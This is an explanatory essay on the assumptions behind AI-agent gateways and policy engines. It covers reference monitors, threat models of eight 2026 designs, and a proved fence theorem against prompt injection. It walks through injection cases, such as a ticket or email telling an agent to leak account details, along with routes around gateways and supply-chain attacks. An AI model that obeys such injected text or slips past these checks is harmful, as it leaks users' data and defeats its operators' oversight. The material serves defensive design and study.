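# Trusted-environment assumptions in AI system security: what a gateway and policy engine can be relied on to protect

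## What is a trusted environment, and what runs in it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. Tools are ordinary program functions that, for example, search a database, issue a refund or send an email. Organisations that deploy agents usually attach rules to these functions. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for compiling such rules into code, gives typical examples: an agent may send money only to known counterparties, may not modify a basic-economy booking, and must get the user's explicit confirmation before a destructive action.

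To enforce rules like these, many designs put a gateway and a policy engine between the model and its tools. Every tool call should pass through the gateway, which allows, changes or stops it. The policy engine uses written rules and facts about the call to decide whether the policy allows it. Both rely on stored policy, keys and state. The enforcement components are the gateway, the policy engine and the data they rely on. The trusted environment is where these components run, and designers assume that the attacker can't reach it.

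The trusted environment is often just another server. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gateway, its policy database and its rate-limit records on machines for which the agent has no credentials. It treats everything else as untrusted, including the agent process, its prompt, every document the model reads and every call it makes.

Suppose a company runs a support agent with three separate tools for reading customer tickets, looking up accounts and sending email. The agent has no password for the customer database or the mail server, because the gateway holds those credentials. The policy lets the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket it is working on.

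### The path of a tool call

Suppose a customer writes that an invoice never arrived. The agent's software passes the ticket to the model, which looks up the account and then produces structured text containing the name of the email tool, a recipient, a subject and a body. No email exists until the surrounding software turns this text into an action, and a gateway can step in before it does.

Much of this traffic now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how an agent's software discovers and calls tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how the application normally intercepts the model's call, sends it to the server that offers the tool, and returns the result to the conversation. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when it released the July 2026 version. That version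 copies the tool's name into a message header, so a gateway can route and authorize a call without parsing the rest of the message. The header is not enough for the support agent, because its rule depends on the recipient as well as the tool.

MCP standardizes the connection but leaves authorization largely to whoever deploys it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that a tool's description can tell an agent how to invoke the tool without guaranteeing that a given invocation is authorized or safe in context. Something other than the description has to check that.

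*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check stage by stage, for a gateway design from the data company Redpanda. First, the platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments that the model writes, so the model cannot choose which policy applies to it. The platform or gateway can add other facts the same way. In a brokerage example from *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026), the agent asks for a client's positions without naming the client, and the gateway adds the name, so the agent cannot ask for somebody else's portfolio. In the support example, the platform would supply the number of the open ticket.

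The next component is the connector (some papers call it an adapter), the code that translates a raw tool call into the caller, action, resource and fields that the policy refers to. The raw call contains only a tool name and some strings. After translation, it amounts to "the support agent is trying to send a message about this ticket to this address", and a rule can apply to that.

The policy engine then compares the address with the one on the ticket, which should come from the ticket system itself. The gate in *NOMOS* follows the same rule, using only facts from real tool results and the user's own turns, never the model's claims about them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a working gateway for model traffic that similarly gathers the state and performs the effects, while the policy engine only decides. Engineers can then test a decision, or replay it later,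 without sending anything.

In the design of Millstone and colleagues, a call is denied by default, but matching rules can permit it or defer it until an outside decision arrives. The gateway may modify a permitted call, for instance by capping the number of records a query can return. It contacts the backend (here the mail server or the customer database) only after these steps, using a credential that the agent never sees.

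The reply passes through the gateway too. When the agent looks up an account, the gateway can drop whole records, remove fields such as a card number, and mask what remains before any of it reaches the model. If the call was denied, the agent receives only notice that the call failed.

Some gateways don't carry out the call themselves. By default, the one Kodathala built returns a verdict, allow or deny, and leaves execution to the agent's software. A denial therefore blocks the call only if that software enforces it. The support company avoids this problem by keeping the mail credential in the gateway, so the agent's software can't send an email that the gateway has denied.

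### Why the model does not make the decision

A company could write "email only the ticket's own customer" into the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and accepts it as guidance for a model, but not as a guarantee.

The main reason is prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads as if its user had written it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, traces the weakness to the fact that models receive instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to separate them. Database engineers dealt with a similar problem through prepared statements, which fix the command before any user's data goes in, but language models have no equivalent. Developers have tried marking off untrusted text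 with delimiters, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them. An agent also cannot simply ignore all the instructions it comes across, because people give agents loosely specified jobs and expect them to pick up further instructions along the way.

In practice, this matters more for some models than for others. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios drawn from recorded agent incidents. Among the models that completed the full evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half the time.

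An attacker might open a ticket and add, below an ordinary complaint, a paragraph telling the assistant to send another customer's account details to an outside address. The model may well comply. If it does, it sends the gateway a well-formed call, the connector reports the recipient, the policy engine finds that the address does not belong to the ticket's customer, and the gateway stops the call. Kodathala says explicitly that a gateway only limits what a deceived model can do and does not keep the model from being deceived.

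The limit stops only messages that the email rule forbids. Suppose the attacker, who opened the ticket, asks for the stolen details to be sent to his own address. The email rule permits the message because he is the ticket's customer. Stopping it requires another rule that restricts look-ups to that customer's account.

### NIST's names for the parts

None of this machinery is specific to AI. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a vocabulary for it. Zero trust is an approach to security that does not trust a request on the basis of the network it comes from. The definitions below follow that standard, except for the policy information point, whose definition comes from NIST's *Glossary* to a later publication.

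| NIST's term | What it does | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Makes and logs the final decision to grant, deny or revoke access | Compares the recipient with the ticket's customer |
| Policy administrator | Carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource, and generates any credential for the session | The part of the gateway that controls use of the mail credential |
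| Policy enforcement point | Enables, monitors and ends the connection between requester and resource | The part of the gateway that the call passes through |
| Policy information point | Supplies information that the decision needs | The ticket system, which records the customer's address |

The policy engine and the policy administrator together form the policy decision point, and some products merge them into one service. Agent gateways tend to combine the administrator with the enforcement point, so "gateway" here refers to both.

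Rose and colleagues also describe the area behind an enforcement point, which they call the implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is treated as screened and the checkpoint can do nothing further about them. A mail server behind a gateway is in a similar position, because it accepts whatever arrives with the gateway's credential. The standard advises keeping the zone as small as possible by moving the enforcement point closer to the resource. Despite its name, zero trust still leaves some components that everyone must rely on, and the standard lists subversion of the decision process among the threats to zero trust systems.

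### The reference monitor

The question of what makes a checkpoint reliable is older still. In 1972 a panel for the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) instead assumed a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run his own programs. An agent under prompt injection is in a comparable position because it has a legitimate place in the system and can compose any request.

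The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. The support agent's row would have "read" under tickets and accounts, and "send, to the ticket's customer" under email.

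Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus themselves and have to meet the same standard. Security engineers now call this property complete mediation.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The current term is tamper resistance: those under the check cannot change the checker, its rules or its records.
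- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody has grounds for saying that it works in every case.

The panel applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would, but this check did not always apply. Programs had to call the operating system for input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

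The same test works for agents, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) uses it to audit current defences. The paper notes that the criteria apply to a mechanism, not a whole system. A single gateway may be only part of that mechanism. If the support agent's machine can open its own network connections, something has to check those too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore allows the monitor to span several enforcement points, such as tool gateways and proxies for outgoing traffic, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it happens.

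### Trusted and trustworthy

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says an agent's TCB includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The paper excludes the model and most tools, but includes any part of a tool that enforcement depends on.

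For the rule about email, the list is longer than the architecture diagram suggests. It includes the gateway, the policy engine, the connector, the text of the rule, the store that holds the mail credential, the operating system they all run on and the administrators who can log in to it. It also includes the ticket system's record of the customer's address. If someone changes that address without authorization, the policy engine will approve email to the wrong recipient even though its comparison works correctly.

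A component is "trusted" if the security guarantee relies on it, so that its failure breaks the guarantee. It is "trustworthy" if it has been shown to deserve that reliance. For example, the connector might read the main recipient of an email but miss the copy line. The policy engine then receives one permitted address while the mail server delivers to two, which breaks the guarantee even though the policy engine and the rule are both in order. The connector in this case is trusted but not trustworthy. Repairing it makes it more trustworthy but doesn't change how much the guarantee relies on it. A model, by contrast, may refuse every injected instruction for a year and remain untrusted, because the security argument does not rely on its good behaviour.

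*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests security properties of MCP-style systems, assumes that its connectors accurately declare their effects and identify the resource they will actually touch. The paper says that calling the connectors "partially trusted" would obscure this assumption, on which enforcement depends.

### The assumption

The trusted-environment assumption is that the attacker may control what the model reads and proposes, but cannot alter, disable, impersonate or bypass the components that check the model's calls, or change the policy, keys or state those components use. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives a close variant as the standard threat model for a reference monitor. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do, what is trusted and which attacks are not considered. In the paper's variant,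 the attacker also knows the policy and the available tools, so the assumption does not require the rules to be secret.

Every security argument has to start from something it does not prove. Here that is the trusted environment, even though it is what an attacker would most like to break. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine and its terminals, that communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. A proof that the gateway's code is correct would still rely on the processor that runs it, and attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of which software was loaded, also relies on the hardware. A designer can, however, choose which assumptions to start from. Without a trusted environment, the company in the example would have to assume that its model resists every misleading ticket anyone might write, with no way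 to list those tickets. Securing one server is more manageable because the company can list the people and programs with access to it and remove access for most of them.

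## What do published designs trust, and what do they leave out of scope?

Papers that propose a gateway for agents usually include a threat model. Comparing several of these models shows which assumptions most designs share, and eight designs from 2026 give enough detail to compare.

Millstone and colleagues designed a gateway called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), and Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, runs on a separate machine. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* describes the Handle-Capability Protocol (HCP), which gives agents references to stored data, called handles, and checks who may use each one. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed, short-lived permit for each approved call. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on where the data in a call came from, so that permission to read a value does not imply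 permission to send it.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which applies logical rules to a record of the events that may have influenced an action. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) covers agents that write their own tools and start other agents. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) translates every proposed action into one standard form before deciding whether it may run.

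| Design | Trusted | What the attacker can do | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBPE, Millstone and colleagues | Agent platform, gateway, connector, owner of the data policy, backend | Set the agent's task or influence text it reads; try repeatedly, encode data, piece it together over several steps | Compromise of the platform or gateway, malicious policy authors, supply-chain attacks, timing and cache side channels, probing to infer the policy, paths around the gateway |
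| HCP, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* | Host, identity configuration, approval channel, policy engine and its stores, connectors | Write tool descriptions and outputs; choose operations and arguments; present another context's handle; alter or replay a pending approval | Malicious connectors, forged host identities, false declarations of permissions or resources, routes outside the runtime |
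| aiAuthZ, Kodathala | Gateway host and its master key, users' signing keys, secure transport | Put any text in the model's context; replay messages; try to take over a session or forge a signature; misuse permitted tools | Compromise of the gateway host, harmful actions that the owner may take, the agent software's own tools, harmful sequences of permitted calls |
| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Policy engine, tool wrapper, gateway, keys, transport, policy, labels on data sources | Control retrieved content, tool outputs and messages between agents | Forged signatures, paths around the tool interface, over-permissive policies, wrongly trusted sources |
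| AGATE, Zhang and colleagues | Decision code, connectors, operator's declarations, stored state; the host's interception of calls, approval events and access controls | Control content the agent reads, or misuse the agent as its user; know the policy; spread an attack over tools and sessions | Direct changes to the host's mechanisms or the operator's configuration; misuse by a user who is also the operator |
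| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | Interception of actions, tracking of influences, monitor, a policy that matches the user's intent | Steer agents through content; use one compromised agent to influence another | Unsafe actions that the policy permits; policies that allow changes to the monitor |
| Agent libOS, Zhang | Runtime and its modules, tool providers, Python interpreter, storage, operating system, human approver, database administrator | Control the model's output, files, tool results, generated code and people's free-text answers | Effects outside the runtime, onward disclosure by a trusted recipient, a verified sandbox, reversal of external effects |
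| Faramesh, Fatmi | Translator into standard form, decision engine, decision log, tools that obey decisions | Try to call tools directly, reword an action to evade the rules, flood the gateway or forge records | Malicious operators, wrong policies, flaws inside tools, a wrongly placed gateway |

These designs all assume an attacker who controls text that the model reads, and none relies on the model to refuse the attacker. Unlike most of them, AGATE also treats the user as a possible attacker. In the support company, that might be an employee who sets the agent to work on accounts unrelated to any ticket. To defend against this, an operator separate from the user declares which tools the agent may use. Under a strict setting, the user cannot approve anything more. Zhang and colleagues say this separation does not apply on a personal machine, where user and operator are the same person. Kodathala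 leaves a comparable case out of scope, since aiAuthZ does nothing about a destructive action that the owner has permission to take.

### Eight assumptions that recur

The entries in the "Trusted" and "Excluded" columns reduce to eight assumptions, listed below with an example of what each means for the company's support agent.

1. Every relevant call passes through the gateway. If the agent's machine also has a working mail program, the email rule covers only some of its email.
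2. The connector describes each call truthfully. The policy engine sees every recipient of a message, including those on the copy line.
3. The caller's identity comes from outside the agent's reach. The support agent cannot pass itself off as the billing agent and pick up a looser policy.
4. The policy says what its owner means. A rule that permits "any address in the ticket" also permits an address that an attacker typed there.
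5. The agent cannot alter the enforcement components. None of its tools can edit the email rule or restart the gateway without it.
6. Nobody else has compromised those components, their host, their keys or their suppliers. The mail credential has not leaked, and the last software update came from the real vendor.
7. Approvals come from an authorized person, over a channel that the agent cannot write to. A supervisor releases a held refund, and a sentence in a ticket saying that the supervisor agreed does nothing.
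8. The backend does only what the gateway authorized. The mail server sends one message to one address and does not forward a copy elsewhere.

All eight designs need the first and fifth assumptions. The seventh matters only where a design can hold some calls until a person decides on them, as OBPE, HCP, AGATE, Agent libOS and Faramesh can. The other assumptions vary in how openly a paper states them and how much work they leave to the people who deploy the system.

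#### Connectors and backends

Assumption 2 covers both reading the arguments correctly and knowing whether a field can safely be left out. In OBPE, the gateway can remove a forbidden field from an update before passing it on. Suppose an agent updates a customer's record and the policy forbids changes to the credit limit. Removing the limit from the request is safe if the backend leaves missing fields unchanged, but it erases the customer's limit if the backend treats missing fields as blank. Millstone and colleagues therefore require the connector to declare, for each operation, whether omission is safe, and to deny the call where it is not. A wrong declaration changes what the backend does even when the rule and the policy engine are correct.

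People have to write much of this description, because the tools seldom supply it. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output. Without that structure, a gateway that should strip card numbers from replies cannot reliably identify which field holds them.

Zhang and colleagues report a gap in AGATE similar to the missed copy line. When an operator pre-authorizes a tool for a particular target, the check passes if any target the connector extracts from the call matches. A message with several recipients could therefore pass even if only one of them is authorized.

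On assumption 8, Agent libOS trusts each tool provider only as far as its declared role requires. But Zhang points out that a tool program started locally runs as ordinary code under the host's account. In HCP, a connector runs in the same process as the policy engine and could call the engine's internal functions or change its data. In both cases, a dishonest component could mishandle a call and may also be able to reach the enforcement components.

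#### Identity and approvals

In OBPE, an agent's identity determines which rules apply to it. The data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy narrows this for a particular agent. An agent that could drop its identity would be bound only by the owner's policy. The guarantee therefore fails if the platform attaches the wrong identity to a call.

aiAuthZ bases authorization on the human user's identity. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and a tool call takes its authority from the latest verified message in the session. An outsider therefore gains nothing by writing text that claims to come from the owner. Kodathala says this protection is decisive only when the attacker and the active user are different people. When the owner asks the agent to read a poisoned document, the injected call carries the owner's authority, and only the rules on arguments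 and call rates restrict it.

HCP protects a pending approval with a cryptographic code, so the approval fails if an attacker alters it or hands it to another caller. The code cannot show that a person read the request before agreeing, and *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* leaves that to the trusted host. Agent libOS trusts the operator's accepted approval but treats free-text answers, even from the same person, as possible attacker input, since either could otherwise end up as an instruction to the model.

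An approval also has to apply only to the request the person saw. Under OBPE, a system that resumes a held call must bind the approval to every part of the call that the policy considers, and the approval cannot override the data owner's refusal. AGATE ties an approval to the session and the exact arguments, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, though, an AGATE approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses, so approving one refund could allow three identical refunds unless another check stops them. AGATE keeps a separate record of repeated actions for this purpose.

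#### What the policy means

No design is presented as able to check whether a policy matches its owner's intent. Millstone and colleagues explain that, given an accurate description of the data, automated analysis of rules written in Cedar, the policy language OBPE uses, can find contradictions, rules that never take effect and policies that deny everything. The analysis cannot show whether the organisation wanted a particular rule.

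AgentCap depends on correct labels as well as correct rules. It rejects a payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted content, so someone has to label which sources are trusted. If that person marks a free-text database field as trusted and customers can write in it, an attacker's account number entered there qualifies as a legitimate recipient. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat these labels as security-critical configuration and provide tools for reviewing the policy, but they say the tools cannot make up for a source wrongly labeled as trusted.

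FORGE's threat model links assumptions 4 and 5, because whether the agent can alter the enforcement components depends partly on what the policy allows. Palumbo and colleagues exclude any policy that authorizes actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changing the policy itself. If the policy lets the support agent run arbitrary commands on the gateway's machine, the agent can use a permitted call to rewrite the email rule. The gateway would check that call correctly but could no longer enforce the original rule on later calls.

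### Attacks that designs commonly exclude

Five kinds of attack recur in the "Excluded" column, though the papers handle them differently.

- Compromise of the gateway or its host. OBPE excludes it, and Kodathala states outright that it defeats aiAuthZ. The same paper says what remains of the audit log in that case. Each log entry depends on the one before, so a change to a single entry shows. Somebody who can rewrite the entire log escapes notice unless the latest link also exists somewhere else.
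- Malicious administrators and policy authors. OBPE excludes policy authors, but its two layers reduce the number who matter, because an agent's builder can only narrow what the data owner allows. Fatmi excludes operators who deploy unsafe policies or authorize harmful actions. Agent libOS counts the database administrator as trusted, because that person can alter the evidence of what happened.
- Supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software before the victim installs it. OBPE names them and sets them aside. Agent libOS counts the suppliers of its optional graphical interface among the things it trusts, since the interface can reach the operator's controls. The other six threat models don't name this attack as such, although HCP's exclusion of compromised connectors covers part of it.
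- Side channels, which leak information through something other than the content of an answer, such as its timing. OBPE excludes timing and cache effects but keeps one close relative in scope. An agent that may count records without seeing them can learn about the hidden ones by asking for counts under different conditions. Millstone and colleagues observed this in a trial and list it as a remaining risk.
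- Paths around the gateway. AgentCap assumes that the attacker has none. HCP limits its claims to a list of entrances and makes none about other routes, such as direct use of the operating system. Kodathala gives the job to whoever deploys aiAuthZ, and supplies a checking tool and a locked-down network configuration to help.

Some designs leave out of scope an attack that others aim to stop. Under aiAuthZ, calls that the policy permits individually can still be harmful in combination. AGATE and FORGE are designed largely to catch such combinations. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads a sensitive file, and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because both the document and the file may have influenced it. Catching such combinations requires a stronger version of assumption 2, because the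 monitor needs a truthful account of everything that may have influenced a call, as well as of the call itself.

### Dependence on what the TCB leaves out

The number of trusted parts listed varies widely between designs. Fatmi names three components for Faramesh, while Agent libOS has more than a dozen, counting the interface. These lists alone do not establish that Faramesh depends on less, and a remark in the AGATE paper shows why.

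AGATE works inside a harness, the software that runs an agent and sends out its tool calls. Zhang and colleagues include three harness functions in their trusted computing base (TCB): intercepting calls, delivering genuine approval events, and controlling access to policy and state. They exclude the rest of the harness but note that AGATE still depends on these three functions, which harness code must perform.

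AGATE uses the same decision code in all three harnesses, but whether a correct decision protects the support company's mail server depends on the harness. DeepSeek Harness lets AGATE stop a call before it runs. In OpenCode, the connection that the paper tested can only record AGATE's finding while the call goes ahead, so the leak is documented but not prevented. OpenClaw can block calls if a deployer builds the policy check into its call path, but the paper's measurements come from a setup that only flagged them.

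Approvals also depend on the harness. Where it can, AGATE infers an approval from events showing that a call waited for permission and then ran successfully. This works as long as the harness actually waits. If a fault let the call run without anyone's approval, AGATE could wrongly infer that someone had approved it.

Faramesh's short list of trusted components leaves out tools and human operators, which Fatmi treats as fallible and possibly hostile. But the same threat model assumes that tools obey the gateway's decisions. A tool that ignores a denial breaks the guarantee, so the part of the tool that obeys those decisions belongs in the TCB, where *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it.

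The paper's argument that nothing can bypass the gateway has the same gap. Fatmi calls the gateway non-bypassable by construction, but the supporting proof defines the tools as reachable only through it. A separate result states that bypass is impossible if and only if the gateway sits on the path of every action with an outside effect. That is correct, but the deployer still has to find out whether another path exists. The paper classes any such path as a deployment mistake, not a failure of the architecture.

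Fatmi also allows the gateway's code to run inside the agent's own software, and says this choice affects speed and fault tolerance but not the meaning of a decision. The choice does change what must be trusted. The paper notes that the embedded version relies on an intact host, and that host also runs the agent. Agent libOS's list is longer partly because the system is bigger, but also because it includes things, such as the operating system and the interpreter, that Faramesh needs just as much but does not list.

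### The case for and against exclusions

Designers could claim very little without exclusions. Someone with full control of the gateway's machine can switch the gateway off, so no gateway can block every unauthorized call under all conditions. Once the designer excludes that person, the promise to block such calls becomes specific enough to test. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao promise that a proposed effect reaches a tool only when it satisfies the configured policy. A single unauthorized call through the AgentCap gateway would refute this, provided the keys were safe.

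Exclusions also help readers interpret a test. When HCP rejects a handle presented by the wrong caller, the experimenters have already identified that caller correctly. The threat model makes clear that this tests authorization and does not test whether an impostor could log in. Exclusions can also divide the work sensibly, because a gateway's designer has no special skill in defending processor caches, and a company may already have someone who handles software updates.

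The objection is that attackers can choose the easiest route, which may be one the design leaves out of scope. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent runtimes while leaving their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without going through the gateway. Nobody had to attack the gateway, because the model had a more convenient tool. A company that installed the gateway but skipped the deployment instructions would be open to the same bypass.

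Kodathala cites two real supply-chain attacks. One involved postmark-mcp, an email package for agents that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to leak email. In the support company, the gateway could approve a proper message to the right customer and the package could still pass its contents to someone else, which is a failure of assumption 8. The other involved tampered versions of LiteLLM, which many companies use as a gateway for model traffic, so assumption 6 fails at the gateway itself. Users downloaded these versions about 47,000 times in the three hours before their removal. The two cases don't establish how common such attacks are compared with prompt injection, but they show that excluding them leaves out a real threat.

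Testing can miss an assumption even when the threat model includes it. AGATE lists its own configuration and state among the assets it protects. Zhang and colleagues report that their probe of this protection used a default file location instead of the installation's actual one, so it did not test access to the real files. They also warn that a call that silently bypasses AGATE may leave neither a record nor a visible gap in the records.

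Where a paper states its conditions also matters. Kodathala claims that the gateway keeps a deceived model within the verified user's authority on every call routed through it, so the main condition is part of the claim. Fatmi writes in the abstract that no execution can occur without passing through the boundary, but states the condition on placement much later. A buyer who reads only the abstracts would think Faramesh the stronger design, though both depend on assumption 1.

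How much an exclusion matters depends on the deployment. Excluding cache timing probably matters little to the support company, since an attacker who writes tickets has no easy way to measure it. Excluding paths around the gateway matters more, because agent software often comes with its own file, shell and web tools. Somebody at the company has to disable those tools and check after each update that they are still off.

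## How does a security guarantee depend on its assumptions?

A gateway's guarantee is a conditional statement. Call the eight assumptions of the previous section A1 to A8, in the order listed there. Let M be the claim that the mechanism works, meaning that the gateway and the policy engine apply the written rules without error. Let P be the property the company wants, for example that the support agent emails only the ticket's own customer. The security argument then has this form:

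A1 and A2 and … and A8 and M ⟹ P

If all the assumptions on the left are true, P is true. If one is false, the argument no longer supports P, but P may still be true. Suppose the connector overlooks the copy line of an email, so A2 is false. Every message still goes only to the right customer as long as the agent leaves the copy line empty, but an attacker could break P by asking the agent for a copy.

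By the same logic, if an email goes to the wrong person, at least one of the nine statements on the left was false, and an investigator can check them in turn. Engineers can also repair a broken argument by narrowing the claim. The company in the example can still claim that emails without a copy line go only to the right customer.

Palumbo and colleagues reduce the conditions for their system, FORGE, to two obligations on whoever builds it. The monitor must check each action before it takes effect, and the facts given to the policy must describe events accurately. The second obligation matters because FORGE's rule language treats any missing fact as false. If nobody has recorded that a file is sensitive, a rule against emailing sensitive files does not apply to it. The engine then evaluates the rule correctly but still allows the email, unless another rule blocks it.

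### Requirements, specifications and trust assumptions

Software engineers described this structure long before language-model agents existed. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine engineers build from the environment around it. A requirement is a condition on the environment. A specification describes the machine, and a programmer can implement it without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson adds in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* that a specification may mention only things the machine shares with its environment, and may constrain only those the machine controls.

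The support company requires that no customer's details reach somebody else's inbox. The gateway cannot observe inboxes, so this cannot be its specification. It can compare the recipients in a translated call with the address on the ticket and refuse the call if they differ. For this check to guarantee the requirement, the company must make assumptions about the environment, namely that A2 and A8 hold and that the address on the ticket belongs to the customer. A perfect gateway meets its specification even if all of these assumptions are false.

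Haley, Laney and colleagues (2005), in *Using trust assumptions with security requirements*, used the term "trust assumptions" for assumptions about how trustworthy a system's components are, including the people. Engineers make them whether or not they write them down, and the assumptions affect how far the analysis extends. A company that trusts its administrators, for instance, will probably not examine what a dishonest one could do. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) later combined trust assumptions with satisfaction arguments, which set out why a system should meet its security requirements. Such an argument can have a formal part that derives the requirement from stated premises and an informal part that gives reasons for believing those premises.

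### PlanTERS: a proof with its conditions stated

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an unusually complete example of a conditional guarantee for agents. The definitions and proofs of its framework, PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

PlanTERS covers agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted content. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. A trusted planner turns her request into three steps: look up her account number, read the email, and have the language model write the summary. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through a monitor, which acts as the gateway and policy engine. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with Alice's account number in the web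 address. If the model follows the instruction and the monitor allows the call, the attacker receives the number.

#### What counts as secure

Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. Dongol uses this comparison because requiring that nothing the attacker sees depend on Alice's private data would be too strict for useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with Alice's free hours reveals private data to whoever asks, as Alice wants it to.

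The comparison depends on a definition of a leak. Take two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the private data are s₁ and s₂. They leak the pair (s₁, s₂) if the attacker supplies the same content in both runs but sees different results:

Inputs(r₁) = Inputs(r₂) and Observations(r₁) ≠ Observations(r₂)

The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference agent leak the same pair. The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones, but the attacker may send them different content. In the summary example, the real agent makes different web requests for two different account numbers, while the reference agent makes no request. The real agent is therefore not relatively secure, because it has a leak that the reference agent lacks.

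The meeting assistant passes even if an attacker's email orders it to send the calendar, because it would have sent the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. It fails if an injected instruction also makes it send a password-reset code, which it would not send in response to any genuine request.

An agent can meet this definition and still leak more than its plan allows. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and answers only yes or no, but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, the plan already allows a guess that tells them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this agent, and the theorem described next holds for that version too.

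#### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. In the Fenced Summariser, Dongol's repaired version of the example, the monitor withdraws the web-fetching tool when it allows the agent to read the email. The model can still attempt the fetch, but the monitor blocks it.

The fence theorem generalises this to every plan, under the following conditions:

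- The fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and no later trusted input restores one.
- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call. It does not run a longer program that changes the values the plan has stored.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The content of an injected call may depend on the secrets, but its timing may not depend on them or on the monitor's earlier answers.
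- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but not the timing. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of calls reaches the attacker between one read and the next.
- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying forever.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it, so nothing visible happens and the reference agent waits. At every other step the two agents do the same thing.

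The second condition is easy to overlook. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan itself sends the attacker a copy of the attacker's own email, so the sending tool has to stay available. An injected program replaces the stored email with a secret without making any call itself, and the plan's own permitted call then sends the secret to the attacker. The runtime can prevent this leak by discarding whatever an injected program writes.

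A fence can also stop the agent from doing its job. The support agent has to send email after reading tickets, which are untrusted, so a fence around the email tool would block every reply. The design would still satisfy relative security, because the reference agent has the same monitor and cannot reply either. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure in this sense. The company could instead have a person approve the exact text of each reply. Dongol proves that, under conditions similar to those above, this is secure against injected attempts to send messages. An attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether some private text exactly matches the approved text.

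#### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Applying the theorem to a running system requires seven further assumptions. The last column of the table describes how the failure of each one would affect the Fenced Summariser.

| Assumption | What it requires | If it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or alter its steps | The monitor still refuses the fetch, but Alice may get no summary or a false one |
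| Complete mediation | No tool call or read of untrusted content gets around the monitor, and the monitor handles requests singly | An unmonitored browser sends the account number out |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | The model can fetch the page before the fence takes effect |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message or public log that repeats the refused web address reveals the number |
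| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or what the agent's internal steps do | Displaying the summary may load an image whose web address contains the number |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | A stored instruction can act in a later session, once the monitor has restored the tool |
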